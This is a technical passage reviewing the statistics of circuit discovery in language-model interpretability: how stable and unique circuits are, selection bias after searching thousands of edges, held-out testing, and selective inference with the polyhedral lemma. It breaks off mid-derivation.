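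On Greater-Than, the lowest index was 0.086, between a circuit of 10 edges and one of 28 that had three edges in common. The index would have been only 0.36 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller one, so the difference in size explains part of the low overlap. Yet six of the seven Greater-Than circuits had almost the same error, with outputs that differed from the full model's on 19% or 20% of prompts. The settings affected which edges the search chose much more than how well the circuit worked.

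The circuit also depends on the corrupted prompt. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the token vectors, the circuits changed with the amount of noise, and their overlap was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2. A different corruption tests which edges carry a different kind of information, so such changes aren't sampling error.

They also varied many settings together and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of them. The methods thus consistently excluded more than 98% of the edges as unimportant, but their selections from the rest varied. Only about half of the 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and fewer than ten appeared in more than 80%. The most common edge, from MLP 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

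### A minimum Jaccard index of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers rerun their search on at least 100 bootstrap datasets and report the mean Jaccard index. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of equal size reach 0.8 if they share 89% of their edges. Only the one-edge circuit reaches this minimum in their own bootstrap results.

A fixed minimum is hard to interpret without knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. If two random circuits each contain a share p of the edges, their expected index is about p/(2 − p). This is 0.0003 for circuits of 20 edges in GPT-2 Small, but 0.33 for circuits that contain half the graph. An index of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance for the small circuits but much closer to it for the large ones.

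*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) gives an example in which chance explains nearly all the agreement between circuits. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in the Lean proof language, then found circuits by training masks. To compare circuits, they grouped the connections by layer and type and took the ten highest-scoring groups. Repeated searches on the same model had an index of 0.78 to 0.80, close to the proposed minimum, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77.

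The way a program breaks ties can also create overlap. Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. On proofs that both models got right, the index between their top ten attention heads was 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by the heads' order in its list, which favours the same heads in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

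### More accurate scores

Wu and colleagues traced some of the variation to EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the total change in a node's output by the average gradient between the corrupted and clean prompts. Every gradient gets the same weight, even one from a stretch where the output hardly moved. Their alternative, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), weights each gradient by the change in output during that step:

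score = sum over k of (z(k+1) − z(k)) · ∇(k).

Here z(k) is the sending node's output at the k-th blend of the two prompts, and ∇(k) is the gradient at the same point.

A simplified version of an example from their proof has two branches whose effects add up. Over three equal steps, the first branch's output rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, while the gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The branch's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 10/9. The second branch's output rises by 1 at every step with a constant gradient of 1/3, so its true effect and both its scores are 1. CEAP therefore ranks the branches correctly, but EAP-IG ranks the first above the second.

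Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always orders branches correctly when their effects simply add up. The proof doesn't cover components that interact, such as the inputs to AND and OR gates.

The tests compared CEAP and EAP-IG on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task and template. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and in many cases more. Both methods built circuits with the same greedy procedure, so the improvement came from the scores. However, CEAP's circuits weren't consistently more faithful, and when edges have nearly equal scores, a hard cutoff can still keep different ones in different samples.

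### Different templates, different circuits

Circuits still vary between templates when the scores are more accurate. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. A circuit made by averaging scores over many templates may therefore combine several different circuits. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

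Méloux and colleagues found an average index of 0.80 for paraphrases, which seems to conflict with this result, but they compared circuits built from whole datasets. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, in templates with quite different grammar. Averaging over a dataset can hide differences between the prompts in it.

One pair of prompts suggests that the differences can matter. The circuits for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent" had 712 and 754 edges, and an index of only 0.126. On the teachers prompt, the full model favoured the right verb form by 0.120 in probability and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072, but the senators circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.224. The teachers circuit did better on the senators prompt, where it recovered most of the effect (0.257 of 0.353). Wu and colleagues present the pair as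 an illustration, not an estimate of how often a circuit fails on another prompt.

Part of the contrast may come from the corrupted prompts. In the senators prompt, corruption changes both the noun and the verb "like", so the circuit may include edges that take grammatical number from that verb. In the teachers prompt, it changes only the last noun. But corruption is unlikely to explain all template dependence. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced IOI circuits without patching and also found that they clustered by template.

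Faithfulness scores for single prompts can be misleading. Faithfulness is a ratio, so it can take extreme values when its denominator, the full model's effect, is close to zero. On one agreement prompt, the distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues found that such values usually come from the small denominator, and that the circuit's output stays fairly close to the model's.

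They also tested whether sparse models, whose weights are mostly zero, use one circuit for all templates. The sparse model they matched with a dense one had 3.7 million nonzero parameters out of 110 million. When the task was to close a quotation in computer code, circuits from different templates had an average index of 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the dense one. On another coding task, both averaged 0.39. Making the weights even sparser raised the overlap between circuits for different templates, but also between circuits for different tasks, so the models may have been reusing more of their components for everything.

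### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this directly with ACDC. In their main task, the model had to continue a random sequence of words that had appeared earlier in the prompt. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

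The circuits varied widely even within a band. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in the circuits from all three samples. Yet a circuit found on one sample worked about as well on another. Across the five models, the ratio of a circuit's accuracy on the other sample to its accuracy on the sample it was found on was between 0.990 and 1.017.

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which might suggest that each band has a specialised mechanism. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly in the condition they came from.

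| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain in accuracy, own condition | Gain in accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

The condition-specific edges helped almost as much in the other conditions as in their own, while the same number of random edges added at most 0.03. They also weren't essential. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the full circuit.

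The condition-specific edges also ranked where Breiman's account predicts. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by EAP-IG score and compared each rank with the number of edges in the circuit. Between 59% and 84% of the condition-specific edges ranked too low to be included in a circuit of that size, though many missed only narrowly. The common edges typically ranked in the top half.

To check that their test could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two rules. With one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and with another, it had to answer from a memorised table. Removing groups of components confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of six of these models. In those six, ACDC circuits for the same rule had an average index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the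 other.

One result fits less well with a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on the rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common ones, but circuits found on the more common words were 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the rare-word circuits contained more edges. On subject–verb agreement, where rare-word circuits weren't systematically larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Whatever the cause, a circuit that loses 20 points of accuracy is not a full substitute. The method also keeps or removes each edge for all token positions at once, so it would miss a difference between frequency bands that use the same edge at different positions.

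In other cases, a difference in structure does correspond to a difference in function. For proofs that combine several rules, Sheng and Fu identified the components that were in the circuit for the whole proof but not in the circuits for its separate rules. In one sparse model, removing these components cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the proof. Accuracy on the separate rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

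Hanna and colleagues found that overlap is informative when the tasks differ. When they ran each task's circuit on other tasks, node overlap explained 74% of the variance in faithfulness and edge overlap explained 70%. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for the same task within each model and found almost no correlation between overlap and transfer. Overlap may help to tell tasks apart, but a claim that one task has several mechanisms also needs a transfer test.

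### Sampling noise and non-uniqueness

Two searches can return different circuits because their samples differ, or because several circuits are equally good. More prompts reduce sampling noise. With 10,000 prompts, the search in the earlier example almost always chose A over B, although a circuit with B might be just as faithful. If A and B had exactly the same average score, the search would choose each half the time, regardless of the number of prompts.

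A search can also be perfectly stable when the answer isn't unique. If ACDC tests the inputs of an OR gate in a fixed order, it keeps the same input every time. Its circuits then have a Jaccard index of 1 across all samples, even though a circuit with the other input is equally faithful. Bootstrap tests can't reveal the alternative circuit because they resample only the prompts, not the testing order.

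Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) tested whether circuits meet this standard in small networks trained on logical functions, where they could list the possible explanations. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, many circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

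For language models, the evidence is less direct. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard note that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but could also result from small samples or inaccurate scores. In GPT-2 Small, the Jaccard indices sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the search moved between a few distinct circuits, but a handful of borderline edges could produce the same pattern. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that searches are unstable and circuits are not unique, but they don't regard the results as proof that the network itself contains several independent pathways.

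Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits on purpose. They trained a mask to find a subgraph of GPT-2 that performs IOI, then trained another with a penalty for reusing the same edges:

penalty = λ · (1/N) · sum of p(e) over the edges e in the first subgraph.

N is the number of edges in the graph, p(e) is the current probability of keeping edge e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

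The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both preferred the right name on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, which gives an index of 0.041. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random subgraphs of these sizes would share about 46 edges. As they found more subgraphs, up to 20, the set of edges common to every subgraph kept shrinking. They also found a subgraph of only three edges that performed the task, and could still find good subgraphs after excluding any one of those edges.

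Greedy search can't be the cause here, because mask training adjusts all the edges together. Replacing ACDC with a global search may give smaller or more faithful circuits, but it would not make the answer unique.

GPT-2 may not normally use all these subgraphs. Chen, Jin and colleagues set every edge outside the subgraph to zero, so the network may have been in an abnormal state. Their accuracy measure requires only that the right name be more probable than the wrong one, so a subgraph can reach 100% accuracy without matching the model's probabilities. With so many possible subgraphs, training may assemble one that solves the task in a way the intact network does not.

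Their own removal test gives some reason for doubt. When they removed the first subgraph and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, even though 93% of the second subgraph's edges were still in place. If the second subgraph were an independent copy of the mechanism, the model should have continued to perform the task. The 96 shared edges may have been vital, or the edges outside both subgraphs may have interfered. The training objective also favoured subgraphs whose removal breaks the task, which makes this result more likely. Still, the result means that two subgraphs can each perform IOI in isolation without being separate mechanisms in the intact model.

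## Selection bias and false findings after a search

A search through thousands of edges can keep some that have no real effect and make the effects of others look too large. Both errors arise when a researcher uses the same prompts to choose the edges and to measure their effects.

### Why selected effects look too large

An edge's measured score is its true average effect plus sampling error. This error averages zero over all the samples a researcher might draw, but it averages above zero over the samples in which the search selects the edge, because an error that raises the score makes selection more likely.

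Suppose an edge has a true average effect of 0.010, its score has a standard error of 0.005, and the search keeps edges that score above 0.015. This edge passes in about 16% of samples, and in those samples its score averages 0.0176, which is 76% too high. If the researcher measures the edge again on new prompts, its score averages 0.010.

The bias is much smaller when the effect is many standard errors from zero. In the earlier example, edges A and B had true averages about 20 standard errors above zero, and the search kept whichever scored higher. The winning edge's score averages 0.1029 and its true effect averages 0.1002, so the score is less than 3% too high on average.

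The same reasoning applies to the edges that ACDC discards. ACDC removes an edge when the measured rise in KL divergence is small, which is more likely when the sample happens to understate the edge's effect. The finished circuit should therefore be somewhat less faithful on new prompts than on the ones used to find it. This is an inference from regression to the mean, not a published measurement of ACDC.

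Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman’s paradox*, measured how much stepwise regression inflates coefficient estimates. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 40 observations with eight predictors, seven of them noise and one with a true coefficient of 0.05. When the stepwise procedure selected the predictor with the real effect, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. A rough calculation gives the same figure. The standard error is about 0.16, and a predictor needs a p-value of 0.15 or less to enter the model, so its estimate has to be at least 0.23 in absolute value. Every selected estimate is therefore more than four times the true value in magnitude, and the average is only 0.168 because some of the estimates are negative.

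### Regression on pure noise

David Freedman's 1983 paper *A note on screening regression equations* examined the extreme case, in which there are no real effects. Freedman generated 100 observations of 50 predictors and a response, all independent random numbers. He fitted a regression with all 50 predictors, kept those with p-values below 0.25, and fitted a second regression to the same data using only those.

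Freedman ran this ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman’s paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times, with these average results:

| | All 50 predictors | Predictors kept after screening |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

The first regression fits about as well as chance predicts, since 50 noise predictors should explain about half the variance of 100 observations. The second is misleading. Screening keeps 12 or 13 predictors on average, and that many noise predictors chosen in advance would explain about 12.5% of the variance. The screened predictors explain 31% because they were selected for happening to fit the data. The F-test assumes that the predictors were chosen in advance, so the excess looks like evidence of a real relationship.

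Confidence intervals also fail after selection. Lukacs and colleagues ran stepwise selection 10,000 times on 40 observations with 20 noise predictors. The 95% intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value, zero, only 41.9% of the time. If selection only discarded predictors with p-values above 0.15, about two thirds of the remaining intervals would contain zero. The actual figure is lower because the selected predictors also make the residuals too small, which narrows the intervals. With an entry threshold of 0.05, none of the intervals contains zero.

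Derksen and Keselman (1992) studied the more realistic case in which some predictors are authentic and others are noise. They simulated backward elimination, forward selection and the mixed stepwise procedure, varying the correlation between predictors, the number of candidate predictors, the sample size and the significance levels for adding and removing predictors. The number of candidates affected how many noise predictors entered the model, and the correlation between predictors affected how often authentic ones entered. Increasing the sample size made little practical difference to the number of authentic predictors found.

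They also found that an analyst can estimate the true R² well by adjusting for all the candidate predictors, instead of only those in the final model. In Alexej's simulation, adjusting the R² of 0.31 for the dozen or so predictors left in the model still gives about 0.21. Adjusting for all 50 candidates gives a value below zero, which correctly suggests that the model explains nothing.

Stepwise selection increased the false positive rate even with 1,000 observations and 100 noise predictors (freerangestats.info, 2024). Frank Harrell likewise warned that more data doesn't help very much, in a 1996 list of objections that appears on East Carolina University's *Stepwise Regression* page. He also objected that stepwise selection produces R² values that are too high and coefficients that are too large, and added that searching all possible subsets solves none of these problems.

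### 32,000 edges with no effect

A circuit search has far more candidates than any of these regressions. If a graph has 32,000 edges and none has a true average effect on the output, each edge's score divided by its standard error is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

If all 32,000 edges in a graph had a true average score of zero, a 5% test would still pass about 1,600 of them. The highest score would be about 4.1 standard errors above zero on average, although a single edge chosen in advance would score that high only about once in 50,000 samples. If the search kept the 1% of edges with the largest absolute scores, those 320 edges would average 2.9 standard errors from zero, but their expected scores on new prompts would still be zero.

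Real edges are not independent. In EAP, all the edges from one head share the same change in activation, and all the edges into one node share the same gradient, so their sampling errors tend to be correlated. This makes the number of false positives less predictable, though the expected number stays the same. If the 32,000 edges formed 320 groups of 100 identical edges, an average of 1,600 would still pass, but the standard deviation would be about 390 instead of 39. The highest score would average only 2.9, because there would be only 320 independent scores.

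The assumption that every effect is zero is also unrealistic. Over 100 prompts, many of the edges that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard patched in GPT-2 Small would have a mean effect about 20 standard errors from zero, far more than chance would produce among 32,000 edges. The pure-noise calculation better describes the weak edges, such as those whose EAP-IG scores changed sign between samples in Nikankin and colleagues' work.

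### What would make an edge false?

In a regression on noise, a false finding is a predictor whose true coefficient is zero. But few edges in a trained network have an effect of exactly zero, because a small change to one node's input usually changes the output slightly, so nearly every edge would be statistically significant with enough prompts. If an edge has an average effect of 0.0001 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a million prompts would put its score two standard errors from zero, though the effect is far too small to explain anything.

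A researcher could instead call an edge false if its average effect over a stated population of prompts is below some minimum, such as 1% of the model's logit difference. But an edge that raises the output on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half would then count as false, even though it matters on every prompt.

An alternative is to call an edge false if the circuit works equally well without it. This definition suits someone who wants a small circuit, but it would make either input to an OR gate false as long as the other is present. It also would not exclude an edge whose effect is large only because of the corrupted prompt. For example, replacing 1517 with 1501 might change something other than how the model compares years, and an edge that carries this other information would pass any test that uses the same corruption.

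### Choices that widen the search

Counting only the edges underestimates the amount of searching, because researchers also choose the threshold, metric, corruption and circuit size. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they are searching over whole circuits as well as edges.

Suppose a researcher tries five thresholds, two metrics and two kinds of corruption, then reports the best of the 20 circuits. If each circuit independently had a 5% chance of passing a check by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. The real chance would be lower, since circuits found on the same prompts resemble each other, but it would still exceed 5%.

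These choices can greatly change the circuit that ACDC finds. Conmy and colleagues ran it on the task of completing Python documentation, with the logit difference as the metric and a threshold of 0.067. With replacement activations from corrupted prompts, ACDC found a circuit with 98 edges, a KL divergence of 0.67 and a logit difference of 0.32, compared with 0.48 for the full model. With zeros instead, it found a circuit with 177 edges, a KL divergence of 3.35 and a logit difference of −2.9.

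In two small transformers compiled from programs, ACDC recovered the correct circuit perfectly at every positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros. It did poorly on both when it used corrupted activations instead. Conmy and colleagues could tell which setting worked because they already had a reference circuit. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no such reference and may prefer the setting that gives the most convincing circuit.

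### Searching networks that cannot do the task

One check is to run the search on a network that lacks the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues did this with the two-layer induction model, whose graph has 305 edges. They shuffled the query, key and value matrices within each layer, which disrupted the computation but left properties such as the average size of the activations unchanged. They then used each search method to look for a subgraph of this "reset" network that reproduced the original network's predictions.

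All the methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained network than on the reset one, so their circuits reflected something the network had learned. But two methods, the gradient ranking of heads and subnetwork probing, also made progress on the reset network, mainly when they replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

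*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) argues that such checks should be routine. Its title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found apparent brain activity because they made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for how many they made. According to the paper, several kinds of interpretability method, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. It recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

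A reset network could provide a formal test of this kind. A researcher might run the complete search on the trained network and on 99 networks shuffled in different ways. If the trained network's circuit had a lower divergence than all 99 others, the p-value would be 0.01. The comparison is fair even if every search uses the same prompts, because each search can benefit equally from chance. However, a shuffled network is a weak baseline. Outperforming it shows that the trained network contains some relevant structure, but half the circuit's edges could still be superfluous.

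### Held-out prompts

A more common check is to evaluate the finished circuit on prompts not used in the search. Conmy and colleagues measured the KL divergence of their induction circuits this way, and the MIB competition measured faithfulness the same way.

Some methods consult their validation prompts so often that they need another set of prompts. One is *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026), which retrains a model slightly so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. In each round, the method removes the lowest-scoring edges, trains a small set of added weights to restore the original outputs, and checks the result on validation prompts. If accuracy falls by more than 5 percentage points, or the model gets noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, the method undoes the round and tries removing fewer edges.

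Every cut has to pass on the validation prompts, so these prompts become part of the search. Senthil Kumar therefore used 2,000 prompts for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for a test that the program read only once, after selecting the circuit. The 96 circuits came from four behaviours, eight models and three random seeds. All 96 met the 5-point limit on the validation prompts, as the selection rule required, and 91 also met it on the test prompts.

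The other five missed the limit by a median of 0.9 points, about one standard error for an accuracy near 90% on 1,000 prompts. Selection bias in these circuits' accuracy was therefore small, probably in part because the validation set was large.

A good test score applies to the circuit as a whole and doesn't show that each edge is necessary. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in each of 19 circuits that were small enough for an exhaustive search. Eleven were exactly minimal, and the other eight contained edges that could be removed. The test prompts were also constructed in the same way as the training prompts, so they can reveal whether a circuit depends on chance patterns in a sample, but not whether it depends on one template or corruption.

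### Statistical tests of six circuits

Faithfulness on new prompts is easier to judge when there is something to compare it with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposed five tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. Earlier researchers had found the other four by hand, for IOI, Greater-Than, induction and Python documentation.

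Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half the prompts. The circuit fails if the data show that its share of wins is outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence.** After the researcher removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. The test measures the dependence between the two sets of scores and compares it with the dependence after randomly re-pairing them.
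- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new edges. An edge counts as unnecessary if the data show that its effect does not exceed at least 90% of these reference effects. Since the test covers every edge in the circuit, they divide the 5% significance level by the number of edges.

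The compiled circuits behaved as expected, which suggests that the tests are sensible. The induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the documentation circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three tests.

In these tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, and a circuit passes if the evidence against it is too weak. A bad circuit can therefore pass if the test uses too few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences between the circuit's scores and the model's. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every prompt fails, while one with large errors in both directions can pass.

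To see how much the minimality failures mattered, Shi and colleagues removed edges from the circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit without much loss of faithfulness. Even the documentation circuit, which had passed the minimality test, contained a few removable edges. The random edges in that small model had effects close to zero, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to count as necessary. Shi and colleagues suggest using the minimality test to choose ACDC's threshold, instead of trying a range of values.

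The two remaining tests compare a circuit with random ones, and their null hypothesis is that the circuit does not stand out from the random ones. The sufficiency test asks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, it has to beat at least 96. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The induction and documentation circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges.

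Beating a random circuit with 90% of the edges is less impressive than it sounds, because the random circuit can still easily miss edges that matter. If each edge had an independent 90% chance of inclusion, a random circuit would contain all 262 edges of the hand-made Greater-Than circuit about once in a trillion draws. Even if only half of those edges mattered, it would contain all of that half about once in a million draws. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths, so the exact probabilities differ, but larger candidate circuits generally have an advantage because a random circuit is less likely to contain all their edges. For this reason, they plotted the chance of containing the whole candidate circuit alongside the faithfulness results.

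A circuit passes the partial necessity test if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit. All four hand-made circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, but some failed when the random circuits came from the whole network. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the candidate circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model, but this result disappeared when Shi and colleagues used zeros instead of corrupted activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found a similar pattern for IOI, where patching 26 heads had a larger effect than patching all 144. Damage from removal alone is therefore a poor measure of circuit quality.

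### Testing a circuit on the prompts that found it

All five tests treat the circuit as fixed before the researcher looks at the data. If the same prompts were used to find the circuit, most of the resulting errors favour it. A search that minimises KL divergence makes the circuit resemble the model on those prompts, so the equivalence test is less likely to detect a difference. The sufficiency test compares the circuit with random ones that were not found by a search.

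In the imaginary graph of 32,000 ineffective edges, the 320 edges with the largest absolute scores have an average absolute score of 2.9 standard errors, compared with about 0.8 for random sets of 320 edges. If the selected set is compared with 100 random sets, it beats all of them. A test of whether it beats at least 90% of random sets would then give a p-value of about 0.00003, even though no edge has any effect. On new prompts, the same 320 edges would beat a random set only about half the time.

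The original result is still true of the prompts in the sample. If a circuit reproduces the model's output on 200 prompts, anyone who runs the network again on those prompts will get the same answer. The error is to treat the p-value as evidence about other prompts.

The six circuits that Shi and colleagues tested are less exposed to this problem than the output of an automated search. Two were compiled from programs, which determined the circuits in advance. The researchers who found the other four didn't use these tests to choose the edges, although they worked with the same kinds of prompts.

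The simplest solution for a circuit found by ACDC or EAP-IG is to run the tests on new prompts. The p-values then have their usual meaning for that circuit, provided the researcher doesn't revise it after a bad result and test it again on the same prompts. When new prompts are scarce, the researcher can instead correct the p-values for the search.

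## Selective inference for a circuit found by search

Statisticians call such corrections selective inference. They produce tests and confidence intervals that stay valid even when the same data were used to choose what to test. An analyst can make every interval wide enough to allow for any search, calculate how one specific search distorts the results, or keep some of the data out of the search. Most of these methods come from regression. For circuits, keeping some data out is the only approach that works with every search method without changing it.

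### Intervals that allow for any search

A predictor's coefficient depends on which other predictors are in the model, so p predictors have p · 2^(p − 1) possible coefficients, or 5,120 for ten predictors. *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) gives a constant K such that, with 95% probability, the estimates of all these coefficients are within K standard errors of their true values. The analyst can then choose a model in any way, even by looking at plots or restarting the selection many times, and report intervals of K standard errors on either side of each estimate. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues, 2018) proves that intervals must hold for all the models simultaneously if they are to be valid however the model is chosen.

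The intervals are wider as a result. K grows at a rate between √(log p) and √p, depending on how the predictors are correlated, and Berk and colleagues could compute it accurately by simulation only up to about 20 predictors. *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) gives 0.866√p as the rate of the upper bound. As a rough extrapolation, that is 156 standard errors for 32,491 predictors, compared with 4.8 if they are uncorrelated and 1.96 for one predictor chosen in advance. An edge whose effect has a standard deviation half its mean would need about 6,000 prompts to be 156 standard errors from zero.

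EAP scores avoid most of this problem. Each edge has the same score whichever circuit it is in, so the intervals need to cover only 32,491 averages. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, puts the cutoff at 4.8 standard errors. An edge whose average score is further than that from zero is significant however the researcher chose it. With a few hundred prompts, though, the normal distribution may be inaccurate so far from its centre. The test also applies to the edge's average EAP score, which may differ from its true patching effect.

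A guarantee that holds on average over all searches can fail when the search makes a mistake. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a contest in which one candidate had a true mean of 4, the others had a true mean of 0, and each measurement had a standard error of 1. They selected the candidate with the highest measurement and gave it a Bonferroni-corrected 90% interval. The interval contained the winner's true mean 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when the wrong candidate won. They argue that an interval should have its stated coverage whichever candidate wins, but acknowledge that other statisticians disagree.

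### Conditioning on the selection event

A conditional test gets that coverage by accounting for the selection event, which is the fact that the search returned this particular result. It compares the observed score only with scores from samples in which the search would have returned the same result.

Suppose a search keeps an edge if its score is more than 2 standard errors from zero in either direction. (The rule in *APP* (2025) is of this general kind, with thresholds based on the standard deviation of the average patching effect.) If the edge has no effect, its score in standard errors, Z, follows a standard normal distribution. For an edge observed at 2.1, the ordinary p-value is P(|Z| ≥ 2.1) = 0.0357, which looks significant. But the researcher would not have tested the edge at all unless |Z| exceeded 2, so the conditional p-value is

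P(|Z| ≥ 2.1 given |Z| > 2) = 0.0357 / 0.0455 = 0.79.

About 79% of the ineffective edges that pass the cutoff would have a score at least this far from zero.

| Score, in standard errors | Ordinary p-value | Conditional p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.036 | 0.79 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 0.0027 | 0.059 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.001 |

A score has to reach about 3.05 to be significant at the 5% level.

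This corrects for the selection of one edge, but not for testing many. In the earlier graph of 32,000 independent edges with no effect, about 1,456 would pass the cutoff, and about 73 of those would have a conditional p-value below 0.05. A Bonferroni correction over the 1,456 would raise the required score to 4.8, the same as a Bonferroni correction over all 32,000 without conditioning, so conditioning has no advantage in this simple case.

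A selected score just above the cutoff can give little information about the true effect. For the score of 2.1, the ordinary 95% interval for the true effect runs from 0.1 to 4.1 standard errors, and the conditional interval runs from −0.7 to 3.2. If the calculation also conditions on the score being positive, which is often necessary in harder problems, the interval runs from −35 to 3.2. It extends so far below zero because even if the true effect were very negative, the rare scores that passed the cutoff would usually be close to it. For a score of 4, the interval that conditions on the sign runs from 1.6 to 6.0, close to the ordinary interval of 2.0 to 6.0.

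### The polyhedral lemma

The same idea works for a search with many steps if linear inequalities describe all its choices. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013) showed this for the lasso, and *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) showed it for forward selection. Both papers assume that the data y follow a normal distribution with a known covariance matrix Σ.

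Forward selection first chooses the predictor most strongly correlated with y, whether positively or negatively. Once the sign of that correlation is fixed, each comparison with another predictor is a pair of linear inequalities in y. Later steps make the same comparisons after adjusting for the predictors already chosen. The first k steps with p predictors give 2pk − k² − k inequalities, or 970 for five steps with 100 predictors. Together they define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and the search makes the same choices in the same order whenever y lies inside it.

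Suppose the analyst wants to test η·y, a weighted sum of the data such as an estimated coefficient. The polyhedral lemma splits the data into two parts:

y = c(η·y) + z, where c = Ση / (η·Ση).

For normal data, z is independent of η·y. If the selection event is Ay ≤ b, substituting for y turns the j-th inequality into

(Ac)ⱼ (η·y) ≤ bⱼ − (Az)ⱼ.

This gives an upper limit on η·y if (Ac)ⱼ is positive and a lower limit if it is negative. If it is zero, the inequality doesn't restrict η·y. The tightest limits, V⁻ and V⁺, depend only on z. Given z and the selection, η·y therefore has a normal distribution cut off at V⁻ and V⁺. If its standard error is s and its observed value is x, the one-sided p-value for no effect is

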